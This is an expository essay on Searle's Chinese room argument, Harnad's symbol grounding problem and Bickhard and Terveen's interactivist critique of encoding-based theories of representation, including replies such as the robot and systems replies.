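# Mark Bickhard on Searle's Chinese Room and Harnad's Symbol Grounding Problem

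## The Chinese room, symbol grounding and Bickhard's critique of encodings

The empty symbol problem belongs to the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. Computer programs work on symbols that mean something to the people who write and use the programs. A payroll clerk reads a string of digits as someone's salary, but the digits mean nothing to the machine that stores and adds them. Philosophers and AI researchers have long disagreed about whether symbols could mean something to any machine, and about what the machine would need.

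The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published his Chinese room argument in 1980, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Bickhard and Terveen discussed both in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995). They agreed that a computer's symbols have no meaning for the computer, but thought Searle's explanation of why was incomplete. They argued that Harnad's proposed solution repeats the mistake that creates the problem, which is an assumption about what representations are. In their view, most work in AI and cognitive science rests on the same assumption.

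In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, which a belief that it is raining has and an undirected anxiety lacks. Bickhard is concerned with one part of intentionality, representational content, which he defined in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993) as a system's knowledge of what a representation is supposed to represent. This content is what makes a representation of a dog represent a dog rather than something else or nothing. Content comes before truth, because a system cannot be right or wrong about a dog until something in it is supposed to be about dogs.

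### Searle's thought experiment

Searle's immediate target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, people say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could also answer such questions because it had a "script", which contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

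Searle did not dispute that such a program is a useful tool for testing ideas about the mind, a position he called weak AI. He objected to strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) tested strong AI by imagining himself in the computer's place. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then gets a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to the shapes in that batch. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the shapes he returns answers, and the English rules the program. In time he gets so good at following the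 rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. His answers in both languages are equally good, although he understands the English stories completely and the Chinese stories not at all. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the answers which stories he understands.

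The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses the reasoning to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that any system could come to understand Chinese by running. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false.

Searle concluded more generally that syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for rearranging them) is not enough to produce semantics (what the symbols mean). A computer's rules apply to shapes, and a person can follow such rules exactly even if the shapes mean nothing to him. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" will print "4" without knowing that "4" means four. Searle meant that the symbols have no interpretation at all as far as the computer is concerned, not that the computer lacks some further knowledge about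 symbols that are already meaningful to it.

Better performance does not refute this argument, because Searle assumed from the start that the answers were perfect. The encyclopedia's entry now introduces the question with language models that write essays and pass professional examinations, and the two premises apply to them unchanged.

Searle's argument is weakest where it infers that the machine doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. Defenders of what Searle called the systems reply concede that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stores of symbols does understand it. Searle answered that he could memorise all of it, do every step in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system, he argued, and still not know the Chinese word for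 hamburger. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block reject this answer because they think the result would be more like two minds in one head. If so, the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese is poor evidence that the Chinese speaker doesn't understand it either.

That exchange is about who would do the understanding. It does not explain what understanding is, and Searle's own account of that is brief. He wrote that he understands English because he is an organism with a certain biological structure, which has the causal power to produce understanding, much as other structures produce milk or carry out photosynthesis. He did not deny that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. He also allowed that a different chemistry might produce understanding. He left it to empirical research to determine which causal powers matter and how they give a thought its content.

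### Harnad's dictionary and the zebra

Harnad edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published Searle's article alongside 27 commentaries. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, he recalled that on a quick reading in 1979 the manuscript looked like one more tedious "Granny Objection" about why people are not computers. He later became one of the argument's defenders and turned its negative result into a problem for cognitive science to solve.

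In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad strictly defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, with explicit rules for combining them. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, and the whole system must allow a systematic interpretation, so that its strings can stand for objects or describe states of affairs. A thermostat does not meet this definition. An engineer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that rule is not explicitly represented inside the thermostat.

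The last requirement is the problem, because a symbol system must be open to interpretation but nothing in the definition supplies an interpreter. Harnad compared such a system to a book, whose words have meaning only because readers bring meanings to them. He asked how the interpretation could be intrinsic to the system rather than parasitic on the meanings in people's heads.

Harnad illustrated the difficulty with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. If you tried to learn Chinese from it as a second language, you would look up one string of unfamiliar characters, find another, and never learn what any of them means. Code-breakers do sometimes manage something like this with ancient scripts, but they can draw on a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese from this dictionary as a *first* language,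 and he thought that task was closer to what a purely symbolic model of the mind has to do.

The standard answer from supporters of symbolic models, including Jerry Fodor, was to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition, because it requires explaining how a system picks out the things its symbols refer to. Searle had already rejected the suggestion that a camera and robot arms would be enough. Harnad proposed building up to symbols in three stages, starting from the senses, rather than simply adding sensors to a finished symbol system.

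Two human abilities, discrimination and identification, need explaining first. People discriminate when they tell two inputs apart and judge how alike they are, for example by comparing two horses. They identify an input when they give it the same name as every other member of its category, such as by calling an animal a horse and not a mule or a donkey.

Harnad proposed iconic representations for discrimination. These are internal analog copies of the patterns that objects project onto the sense organs, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. The system compares two inputs by superimposing their icons and registering the mismatch. Icons are not enough for identification because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, so the system would still have to work out which icons came from horses.

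Identification therefore requires categorical representations. The system forms these by filtering its icons down to the invariant features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them. Some feature detectors may be innate, but Harnad expected a creature to learn most of them and suggested neural networks as the mechanism. A network would receive icons and feedback about their names, then adjust the weight it gives each feature until it named new cases correctly. Its output would connect the name "horse" to the animals.

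Symbolic representations come last, when the system strings such names together into descriptions. Harnad's example is:

"Zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who can identify horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight if told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. The definition is crude, since a horse in a striped blanket would also satisfy it, but it shows how "zebra" can inherit its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". Harnad held that the rest of a language could inherit grounding in the same way, by composition from a set of elementary symbols.

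In Harnad's account, the sensory stages have no meaning on their own. He wrote that an icon no more means the horse than the image in a camera does. He called a bare stock of category names an "inert taxonomy", in which "horse" is only a response the system reliably makes when a horse is present. He allowed talk of meaning once the names combine systematically into propositions. He also required the system to meet the formal definition of a symbol system and to be able to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. Passing both tests would fix the interpretation of the symbols and make it intrinsic to the system. It would not guarantee that the model had captured subjective meaning, though Harnad thought it was as close as anyone could hope to get.

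In the zebra example, then, the new symbol "zebra" gets any meaning it has from the older symbols "horse" and "stripes", so the scheme depends on what meaning those two already have. Bickhard's argument against encodings is about this kind of transfer.

### Bickhard, Terveen and the 1995 book

Mark Bickhard came to the subject through psychology. He studied mathematics and statistics at the University of Chicago and took a doctorate there in human development in 1973 (Bickhard, 2016, *Vita*). He taught educational psychology at the University of Texas at Austin and kept up a private practice as a psychotherapist until 1990, when he moved to Lehigh University in Pennsylvania as professor of cognitive robotics and the philosophy of knowledge. Loren Terveen worked on human-computer interfaces at AT&T Bell Laboratories.

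The book presents the views of both Bickhard and Terveen, but its underlying theory predates their collaboration, since Bickhard had already published a book on the nature of representation with D. M. Richie in 1983. Bickhard and Terveen use the theory to survey AI and cognitive science project by project, from the general problem-solving system SOAR and the common-sense database CYC to neural networks and robotics. They discuss Searle early, in a chapter on current criticisms of the field, as one of several critics who had noticed that something was wrong. They discuss Harnad later, in a chapter on representation.

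The neuroscientist Romain Brette criticised his field's habit of describing the brain as a code. Mirski and Bickhard (2019) replied in *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor* that the problem extends to models of cognition well outside neuroscience.

### Encodings and the incoherence argument

In Morse code, three dots stand in for the letter S and three dashes for the letter O. This is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots and dashes but not letters. Bit patterns in a computer are similarly useful because a machine can store and rearrange them faster than anyone could with characters on paper. Such stand-ins change the form and medium of a representation.

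An encoding does not supply any content. In Morse code, three dots represent S because somebody who already had the letter chose them to stand for it. A person who had never seen the letter S would learn nothing about it from three dots. Bickhard says that an encoding borrows whatever content it has from the representation it stands in for. He calls the view that all representation works like this encodingism, and he argues that it is self-contradictory.

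1. An encoding has content only if it borrows that content from another representation.
2. The lender may be an encoding too. "X" can stand in for "Y", and "Y" for "Z". But the chain cannot go on for ever, because then nothing in it would have any content to lend.
3. So there is a lowest level, and the representations at that level do not borrow from any others.
4. If all representations are encodings, the ones at the lowest level are encodings as well.
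5. Take one of these and call it "X". It must have content, since it is a representation, and it cannot get the content from any other representation. The only source left is "X".
6. That yields the statement that "X" represents whatever "X" represents. The statement is true of any mark whatever and gives "X" no content. "X" is therefore empty, and so it is not an encoding after all, which contradicts step 4.

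Bickhard's argument allows for encodings such as Morse code, which borrows from the alphabet, as the alphabet does from spoken language. He regards such encodings as real, unproblematic and very useful, and objects only to the idea that they could be the basic kind of representation. The basic kind has to get its content from things that are not themselves representations. His own candidate, interactivism, starts from a system's indications of what it could do next, and these indications can be wrong.

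Step 2 rules out an endless chain of borrowing. A closed loop, in which "X" borrows its content from "Y" and "Y" from "X", also fails. Harnad's dictionary is such a loop, and his verdict on it applies here, since symbols that only borrow content from one another never acquire any. A philosopher who thinks a symbol's meaning is just its place in a network of other symbols will disagree, but that philosopher has also given up the idea of borrowed content on which encodingism, as Bickhard defines it, rests.

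Step 1 is the premise most likely to meet resistance. Most researchers who speak of encodings in the brain are not thinking of stand-ins like Morse code, but of states inside an animal that correspond reliably, and for causal reasons, to something outside it. On their view, "X" at the lowest level gets its content from the world, so it doesn't need to get it from another representation or from itself. If they are right, the contradiction doesn't arise. Bickhard therefore has to show that the other things people call encodings are also stand-ins, and he goes through them.

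In the easiest case, a designer or user decides that "X" represents Y. To do this, they must already have some way of representing Y, which "X" then stands in for. The computer does not know about this arrangement. Bickhard makes the same point in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* with a symbol on a map. The symbol represents something for a reader who knows what it represents, and its content comes from the reader's prior idea of the thing.

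The frog is a harder case. Certain patterns of activity in a frog's retina correspond to certain patterns of light, which in turn correspond to passing flies, and the frog flicks out its tongue. A scientist who can see both the retina and the light may well say that one encodes the other. Bickhard agrees that the correspondence exists, that it helps the frog eat, and that frogs presumably represent something. But he denies that the correspondence gives the frog any content, because the frog, unlike the scientist, has access only to the activity in its own nerves. He says the same of correspondences produced by transduction, the conversion of light into nerve signals, or by training a neural network. "Correspondences are cheap", he writes, since every regularity in nature provides any number of them and hardly any are representations.

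A dilemma underlies these cases. Either the system does not know what its inner state corresponds to, and so learns nothing from the correspondence, or it does know, and so already had the content. Whether this is fair depends on what "know" means. A defender of correspondence can answer that an animal need not know about the link to represent by means of it, just as it need not know about its liver to digest. Bickhard has a good reply to part of this. He argues that a causal link alone is not enough for representation, or else representations would be everywhere. But this does not show that no more specific kind of causal link could be enough. The six steps refute encodingism as he defines it, but they do not establish how much of cognitive science fits that definition.

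The most interesting of Bickhard's corollaries concerns the origin of representation. There were no representations just after the Big Bang and there are some now, so representation must have come from things that were not representations. It could not have begun with encodings, because an encoding borrows its content from an existing representation. Fodor similarly saw no way for a mind to learn basic concepts it lacked, so he concluded that all basic concepts must be innate. Bickhard replies that this only moves the problem, because if nothing can create a basic encoding, evolution cannot either.

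Another corollary comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget: if our representations were copies of the world, we would already have to know the world to make them. A third is the old sceptical worry that we can check a representation only against other representations. Bickhard accepts this reasoning only for encodings. These arguments make the problems with encodingism easier to see, but they are not independent evidence against correspondence theories, since each relies on the same premise about borrowing.

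### The empty symbol problem

Searle, Harnad and Bickhard all say, in much the same words, that a computer's symbols have no meaning for the computer itself. Searle located a computer's apparent intentionality only in the minds of its programmers and users. Harnad called the meaning of its symbols parasitic on the meanings in our heads. Bickhard describes the symbols as empty except to a designer, user or observer. He treats "the empty symbol problem", a label he credits to Block and others, and Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" as two names for the same problem.

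Bickhard and Harnad disagree about how widely the problem applies. Bickhard remarks that Harnad had presented a critique much like the incoherence argument as early as 1987, but seemed to think that it applied only to symbols. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle wrote that he and Harnad agreed that the Chinese room defeats strong AI, but on little else. Bickhard agrees with both of them that running a program does not give its symbols any meaning for the machine that runs it.

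## What Bickhard accepts and rejects in Searle's argument

Bickhard and Terveen accept Searle's conclusion, but for a different reason. Searle relies on the man's own report that he understands no Chinese. Bickhard treats representational content as prior to any question about consciousness, so a system could have content without being aware of it. If he is right, the man might have Chinese content without noticing, and his sincere denial is weak evidence that he has none. Bickhard thinks the symbols are empty because they are stand-ins, which must get their content from something that already has it, and the program supplies none, whether a man or a computer runs it. This difference affects how he and Terveen judge two replies to Searle.

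### The robot reply

Supporters of the robot reply think the room fails to understand Chinese because it deals with the world only through slips of paper. They would put the computer inside a robot with arms and legs controlled by the program and a television camera for eyes. The robot could see a hamburger, pick it up and hand it over when someone asked for it in Chinese. They say this robot would understand the Chinese word for hamburger.

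Searle answered by moving the man into the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors in the limbs. He still follows the same kind of rule book, and nobody tells him where the symbols come from or what they do, so he doesn't know that one batch came from a camera pointed at a hamburger or that his last output raised an arm. Searle added that anyone who thinks the camera and limbs make the difference has already conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

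Bickhard and Terveen hold that a system represents by indicating what it could do next, so a system that never acts has nothing to indicate. They therefore agree with the robot's defenders that interaction matters. But they also agree with Searle that adding a camera and limbs to a program is not enough. The program receives the camera's signal as one more shape. The signal corresponds to a hamburger, but the robot is no better able than Bickhard's frog to use that fact.

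The history of Bickhard's own theory also shows why he thinks interaction is insufficient. Bickhard (2016) recalls in *Inter- and En- activism* that he began in 1973 with two Moore machines, abstract devices with a finite number of internal states and an output for each state. He connected them so that each machine's outputs were the other's inputs, and treated one as the system and the other as its environment. Some strings of inputs would take the system from its starting state to one of its final states. Since the environment produced those inputs partly in response to what the system did, reaching a final state depended on what the environment was like. Bickhard called this a "knowing" relationship. In 1980, he added the idea that a system's indications of further interactions could be true or false, and that this could make them representations. Since the two machines already interacted,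 this idea added something beyond interaction.

Searle's answer works less well against a robot that uses the results of its actions. Such a robot might close its hand, check for pressure on the fingers, find none and try again. The whole loop runs through the man in its head, who sees only shapes. His ignorance doesn't show that the robot has failed to detect its mistake, just as a single nerve cell's lack of understanding doesn't show that a person has failed to detect one. Searle can say, as he did to defenders of the systems reply, that nothing in the robot understands. But Bickhard's theory makes detectable error central to representation, so he can't simply agree. By that standard, the robot might have some content even with Searle doing the work, depending on how it was organised.

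### The charge that Searle only simulates a computer

The computer scientist Patrick Hayes denies that Searle is running a program at all, in an electronic debate published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992). Hayes thinks the common description of a computer as reading and obeying instructions is a metaphor that misled Searle. In his account, nobody inside the computer reads anything. When a rule moves into a processor, it puts the processor into a new state, and that state causes the changes that people describe as following the rule.

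Searle reads each rule, decides to follow it and perhaps wonders what the task is for. Hayes compares him to a programmer who looks for a fault by working through the steps with pencil and paper, which simulates a run of the program without actually running it. Searle could also stop and take a nap, which Hayes says a mere machine cannot do. If the program isn't running, Searle's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about what a running program would produce.

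Hayes allows that Searle might memorise the rules so thoroughly that they began to operate without his deciding to follow them. Searle would then be running the program, but Hayes expects that he would fall into a kind of coma while something else took over his hearing, attention and jaw. To test for this, Hayes suggests that someone waiting for an answer in Chinese ask in English how it's going. If Searle replies that he is trying to keep track of the rules, he is only simulating. If the speaker seems not to know English, there is plausibly a second mind in Searle's body, and Searle's report that he understands no Chinese isn't about that mind.

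Harnad objected that computationalists had always said implementation details don't matter, so if Hayes now requires a special kind of implementation, he has given up that view. Hayes replied that Searle's performance was not an implementation at all, so he was not preferring one implementation to another. The philosopher Ned Block saw no reason why a mindful implementation would not be a real one. Block's objection is hard to answer. If the man reliably makes every change of state that the program requires, his boredom seems no more relevant than the colour of a computer's case. The nap also proves little, because operating systems routinely suspend and resume programs.

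Searle later came to doubt that computers follow syntactic rules. The philosopher John Preston describes this as apparently Searle's only major change of mind on these issues, and connects it with Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. The change brought Searle closer to Hayes on what computers do, but he concluded that strong AI was too poorly defined to be either true or false, not that the Chinese room argument fails.

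Bickhard and Terveen say their view partly converges with Hayes's. They agree with him that a list of formal rules leaves out something important about a working machine, and like him they want an explanation without an inner reader. In Bickhard's theory, an indication of what the system could do next works by influencing what the system does, so nothing inside has to interpret it.

But they deny that causality as such is what's missing. The computer that adds up a payroll has all the causation Hayes asks for. Its rules cause its changes of state without a person inside reading them, yet its digits still mean nothing to it. Causal connections with the outside world don't help by themselves either, if Bickhard is right that correspondences are easy to come by. Even if Hayes is right that Searle's experiment is an unfair test of strong AI, it doesn't follow that a properly running program would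 pass a fair one.

### Order without duration

Bickhard and Terveen also argue that formal computation leaves out time. The standard formal model is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time, according to a table of rules. Bickhard sets out the argument more fully in *Toward a Model of Functional Brain Processes*. The theory specifies the order of a Turing machine's steps but not how long they take. Each step could take a microsecond or a year, or the steps could vary in length, and the machine would still go through the same states and print the same answer.

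Interaction depends on timing, because actions can fail by being too fast or too slow. A fielder who makes all the right movements in the right order, but half a second late, misses the catch. A system that acts in the world therefore has to coordinate its timing with the world's. Because Bickhard holds that representation arises in interaction, he concludes that it needs timing as well, and that no theory of computation that leaves out duration can account for it. For this reason, he and D. M. Richie gave up abstract machines in 1983 and turned to dynamic systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time.

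Bickhard accepts the obvious reply that real computers have clocks, and says this makes them more than Turing machines. His argument therefore counts against the claim Searle attacked, that running the right program is enough whatever the speed of the steps, but not against computers as such.

Bickhard thinks computers and brains keep time differently. A computer has a clock and special timing circuits, but he thinks it was easier for evolution to put clocks everywhere. A clock is functionally an oscillator, so he expects a nervous system to consist of oscillators that modulate one another's activity. In the extreme case, one oscillator switches another on or off. Since an engineer can build a Turing machine out of switches, such a system can do whatever a Turing machine can, and it has timing built in.

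Bickhard finds evidence in the brain of the many clocks he expects. Many neurons have rhythms of their own, even without input. Some chemical messengers diffuse through whole populations of cells instead of crossing a single synapse. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, also release transmitters and alter how synapses work. He says that these facts and his model of representation entail each other, which is too strong. The facts are good evidence that brains keep time in many places and on many scales. They don't show that a system with one central clock could not represent anything, and Bickhard's only reason for expecting many clocks is that they were easier to evolve.

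If the man in the room had a clock, his rule book could tell him to hand out a certain shape within two seconds of receiving another. He could follow this rule without knowing what either shape means, so Searle could treat the clock just as he treated the camera. Bickhard can accept that, since he presents timing as a requirement for representation rather than its source. But then the lack of a clock does not explain why the man's symbols are meaningless.

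The man would be too slow to control a walking robot. A processor that carries out a billion steps a second does in one second what would take him nearly 32 years at one step a second, so the robot would fall well before he worked out where to put its foot. At a human pace, he does not reproduce the robot's interaction with the world, and we can conclude nothing about a walking robot from his failure to understand. Searle can avoid this objection by imagining a man who works a billion times faster. That man would keep up and could still say that the shapes meant nothing to him. Speed hardly matters in the original room, because someone can be slow to answer letters and still understand every word.

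A defender of strong AI could also respond by adding durations to the program. Engineers who write software for brakes or aircraft specify deadlines, and computer scientists have formal models, such as timed automata, in which the length of a delay affects what the machine does next. Bickhard could reply that a specified duration isn't an actual duration, because some physical thing has to take that amount of time. This is true, but it is equally true of order, since a list of steps doesn't happen in sequence until some physical thing goes through them. Bickhard's point shows that the Turing machine is not a complete model of an interacting system, but it doesn't show that no formal description could include what the Turing machine omits.

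### What a machine would need

Searle tied understanding to the causal powers of the brain, but he did not say that only living tissue could have them. Searle (1990) wrote that for all anyone knew it might be possible to make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He objected to the idea that such a machine would think merely because of its program. In a 2010 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he explained that very different physical systems can run the same program, so specifying only the program leaves out "the biologically specific powers of the brain" that cause thought.

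Searle and Bickhard both allow that an artificial machine might represent things. They disagree about how much anyone can say in advance about what such a machine would need. Searle pointed to the brain and left the rest to research. Bickhard thinks he can describe the necessary organisation, and in 1993 he offered interactivism as a framework for building machines with genuine representation. His *Levels of Representationality* describes a framework for cognition "whether natural or artificial", with ten levels that run up to language and consciousness.

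An ordinary thermostat is near the bottom of that scale. It can do its job only if heat doesn't escape faster than the furnace can replace it, so its operation presupposes something about the room, although nothing inside the thermostat encodes the presupposition. Bickhard does not claim that the thermostat has beliefs, and he notes that we can speak of its presuppositions only after crediting it with something like a purpose. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build a machine with content of its own, because the thermostat's purpose belongs to the people who want a warm room. Its success or failure seems to depend on them, just as the meaning of a computer's symbols does.

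Bickhard's later work supplies a purpose that doesn't come from a user. *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) gives a thermodynamic account of function, which Bickhard (2016) illustrates with an atom and a candle flame. An atom stays as it is when left alone. A flame goes out without a steady supply of fuel and oxygen, which it helps to maintain by melting and vaporising wax and drawing in fresh air. Whatever helps such a process continue is useful to it, whether or not anyone is watching. A bacterium can also switch between swimming and tumbling depending on whether it is moving towards more sugar or less. For Bickhard, an indication of what to do next can be right or wrong for such a system because the system can fail to keep itself going.

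Requiring a machine to help maintain its own existence makes the class of suitable machines much smaller than Bickhard's earlier statements suggest. A desktop computer fails this requirement, because it can sit unplugged for a year and still work, and nothing it calculates helps keep it in existence. A robot that found its own power would come closer, but its body would also survive a flat battery. Bickhard's machine begins to look like an organism, which brings him nearer to Searle. His account still gives engineers more guidance than Searle's phrase "causal powers equal to the brain's", which doesn't help them decide what to build. It also gives critics more to attack, since they can grant that a flame maintains itself and still ask why being right or wrong about hamburgers should depend on thermodynamics.

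Searle might not have accepted that the machine Bickhard describes understood anything, even if someone built it. By 2010 he stated the conclusion of the Chinese room argument in terms of consciousness as well as intentionality, so he would have wanted to know whether the machine was conscious. Bickhard would first ask whether the machine could be wrong about what it was able to do, and could discover that it was wrong. In *The Whole Person*, Bickhard (2025) discusses Searle's account of intentionality in the part on reflective consciousness, well after his analysis of rival theories of representation.

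## Harnad's claim that sensors escape the Chinese room

Harnad accepts Searle's argument and requires any good model of the mind to withstand it. A program that only rearranges symbols fails this test, because Searle can do everything the program does and still understand nothing. In *Minds, Machines and Searle*, Harnad (1989) argued that models with nonsymbolic parts, most importantly sensors, are immune. Searle can carry out all of a robot's symbol operations without understanding them, but according to Harnad he can't do what its visual sensors do without seeing.

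### Why Searle cannot take the robot's place

Ordinarily, the only way to be certain whether another creature or machine has a mind would be to become it. Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors*, describes one exception, which he calls "Searle's Periscope". Computationalists hold that being in a mental state is just running the right program, whatever the hardware. If so, anyone who runs the program for understanding Chinese must understand Chinese. Searle runs it and reports that he doesn't. Harnad allows that a particular computer might still understand because of special properties of its silicon, but not because of the program.

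The periscope works only where hardware makes no difference, and hardware does make a difference for sensors. A program can simulate a furnace in every detail without warming the room, and a simulated eye likewise doesn't convert any light. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, Harnad (2001) therefore counts sensors among the things that nobody can reproduce just by running a program.

Harnad asks whether a robot standing in front of a statue of the Buddha really sees it. Searle could try to copy the robot in two ways. He could sit inside and receive only the signals its camera has already produced. But then he does only part of what the robot does, so his not seeing the statue is no evidence about whether the whole robot sees it. Or he could also do the camera's work by looking at the statue himself, but then he sees it. Either way, he can't truthfully report that he did everything the robot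 does and didn't see the statue.

The robot in this argument has to pass the Total Turing Test. Harnad calls Alan Turing's original test the pen-pal version because it uses only written messages, and he insists that a machine must be able to keep passing it for a lifetime. The Total Turing Test adds everything people can do with the things their words are about, such as telling them apart, handling them, naming them and describing them. Harnad thinks that even a pen pal needs some of these abilities. For example, you could enclose a blue object with your letter and ask for an opinion of it, which a computer without sensors couldn't give.

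Harnad does not extend this immunity to neural networks, which some researchers hoped would escape Searle's argument because their units all work at once. He imagined three rooms, with a real network in the first, an ordinary computer simulating that network in the second, and Searle carrying out the same simulation by hand in the third. Searle understands nothing, so the simulation doesn't produce understanding. The real network goes through the same states and differs only in doing many steps simultaneously. Unless someone can say why simultaneity should matter to a mind, Harnad sees no reason to make an exception for it. He thinks transduction does matter, because without it the robot could not deal with real objects at all.

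Searle thought this looked like the robot reply again, and he gave the same answer, imagining himself in the robot's head. By Harnad's reasoning, that answer leaves out the camera and the motors. In an entry for the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Harnad wrote that the robot reply had contained "the seeds of an answer", but that its defenders had wasted the sensors by using them to support the systems reply.

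### Whether Harnad assumes that the robot sees

Bickhard and Terveen object in their 1995 book that Harnad assumes what is in dispute, that the robot sees. If Searle does the robot's work and sees nothing, he has failed to copy the robot only if the robot sees. They compare Harnad's argument with a reply that a defender of strong AI might make to the original experiment. The defender would say that a computer running the right program understands Chinese and Searle doesn't, so Searle has failed to copy the computer. This would persuade only people who already believed that the computer understands.

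The comparison is unfair to the first half of Harnad's dilemma. When Searle receives only the camera's output, Harnad can say what he has left out without mentioning seeing at all: he has not converted any light into signals. The defender of strong AI can't point to a similar omission. Searle has followed every rule, and on that defender's own theory nothing else matters. (Hayes did try to find an omission, by denying that Searle was really running the program.)

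The comparison is much stronger against the second half. When Searle looks at the statue, he sees it because he has human eyes and a human brain, so we can't infer from his case whether a robot with a camera and different machinery behind it would see anything.

Harnad can avoid the charge of circularity if he claims only that Searle's argument doesn't apply to the robot. This claim assumes only that Searle can't do all the robot's work and then report seeing nothing, not that the robot sees. Harnad often states the claim this modestly. In 1990 he wrote that even the Total Turing Test is "no guarantor" of a mind. Replying to Searle in 1993, he went further and asked whether a grounded robot's symbols might have only a stronger form of the meaning that outsiders give to symbols in a book.

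But immunity in this sense is worth very little, because rocks are immune to Searle's argument too. Harnad himself points out that nobody can show that a rock lacks a mind, because nobody can be the rock. Searle made a similar complaint about the Total Turing Test: "Maybe so, but who cares?" He thought Harnad had picked transduction because it blocked the argument, not because of anything known about how brains produce thought. He also denied that matching a person's behaviour shows much about what is going on inside, since an electric engine can match the power of a petrol engine while working quite differently.

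Harnad answered that researchers need some way to tell which properties of the brain matter, and that the best guide is what it takes to do everything a person can do. This is a sensible defence of the Total Turing Test as a research target, but it doesn't depend on the test being immune to Searle's Chinese room argument.

Harnad also draws conclusions that the robot's immunity to Searle's argument can't support. He takes it as a sign that transduction is more than a peripheral matter of getting data into a computer, and he writes that groundedness is surely as necessary to thinking as being airborne is to flying. Bickhard and Terveen's objection is a good one against this larger claim. To conclude that what Searle can't copy helps to produce a mind, Harnad needs some reason to think it has to do with having a mind.

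### Sunburn and photocells

Bickhard and Terveen also deny that Searle would have to see in order to transduce light. If he lies on a beach, he transduces sunlight into sunburn. He could also act as a photocell that opens a door. We might picture him with his eyes shut, pressing a switch whenever he feels the sun on his arm. The door would then open in response to light without him seeing anything.

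Harnad's dilemma omits this possibility. Searle does all the energy conversion himself, without receiving signals from somebody else's camera or looking at anything, and he can truthfully report that he had no visual experience while doing it.

Harnad would answer that his claim concerns transduction on the scale of the Total Turing Test, in a robot that can recognise by sight whatever a person can. Such a robot does differ from an automatic door, but it is hard to see how the difference supports his claim about transduction in particular. A camera has millions of light-sensitive elements, and each does about as much as the photocell on the door. If one element can do its job without any seeing, so can each of the others. Harnad could say that the seeing belongs to the whole robot and not to its parts, as defenders of the systems reply say about understanding. But then the robot sees because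 of how it organises and uses the signals, and it no longer matters that they began as light. He partly accepts this, since he expects a successful robot to need "many other dynamical internal mechanisms" besides its sensors.

Bickhard thinks a system can have representational content without being aware of it, so he can't treat Searle's sincere report of seeing nothing as proof that Searle had no content. The examples still work against Harnad, because Harnad trusts such reports. He relies on Searle's report of not understanding Chinese when he uses the Chinese room against strong AI.

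Bickhard and Terveen argue that Harnad's argument shifts between two meanings of "transduction". Strictly, it means converting one form of energy into another, which Searle can't do by shuffling symbols but can easily do without seeing. More loosely, it means a cognitive achievement, something like taking in how things look. Searle can't do that without seeing, but Harnad would have to show that a robot's camera does it.

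Bickhard had found the same unjustified step in a 1981 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They rightly said that an animal's visual system must have states that vary with the light, or vision would be useless. But they then said that the visual system transduces *that* the light is so-and-so. The word "that" adds content, which doesn't follow from variation alone, since sunburn also varies with the light and nobody takes sunburn to represent anything.

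### Dyer's simulated room and Boyle's camera

In *Intentionality and Computationalism*, the computer scientist Michael Dyer, a believer in strong AI, attacked Harnad from the opposite side, arguing that a robot doesn't need transducers. Suppose a robot is looking at a chair. A programmer could simulate the chair, the room and the robot's body along with its brain, and feed the simulated brain the same signals that real eyes and limbs would have sent. When the brain issues a command to move, the program works out the robot's new position and changes the signals to match. Dyer concludes that the robot is grounded in its simulated room, even though no real light has reached a sensor.

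He also thought written questions could test grounding. An examiner might ask how an apple feels when you rub it against your cheek, or how much of your stomach shows if you pull up your shirt and hold it with your chin. To answer, a machine would need internal representations good enough to control a real body or to imagine having one.

Harnad replied that simulated environments produce only simulated grounding, just as simulated aeroplanes produce only simulated flight. A purely symbolic machine could pass a simulated Total Turing Test, but that amounts to the pen-pal test. The comparison with flight isn't decisive. Everyone agrees that a simulated aeroplane doesn't fly, but Dyer's simulated brain could be put into a real robot and cope with real chairs, using the same internal states it used in the simulation. Harnad has to say that those states become grounded at the moment of connection,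 although nothing inside the machine has changed.

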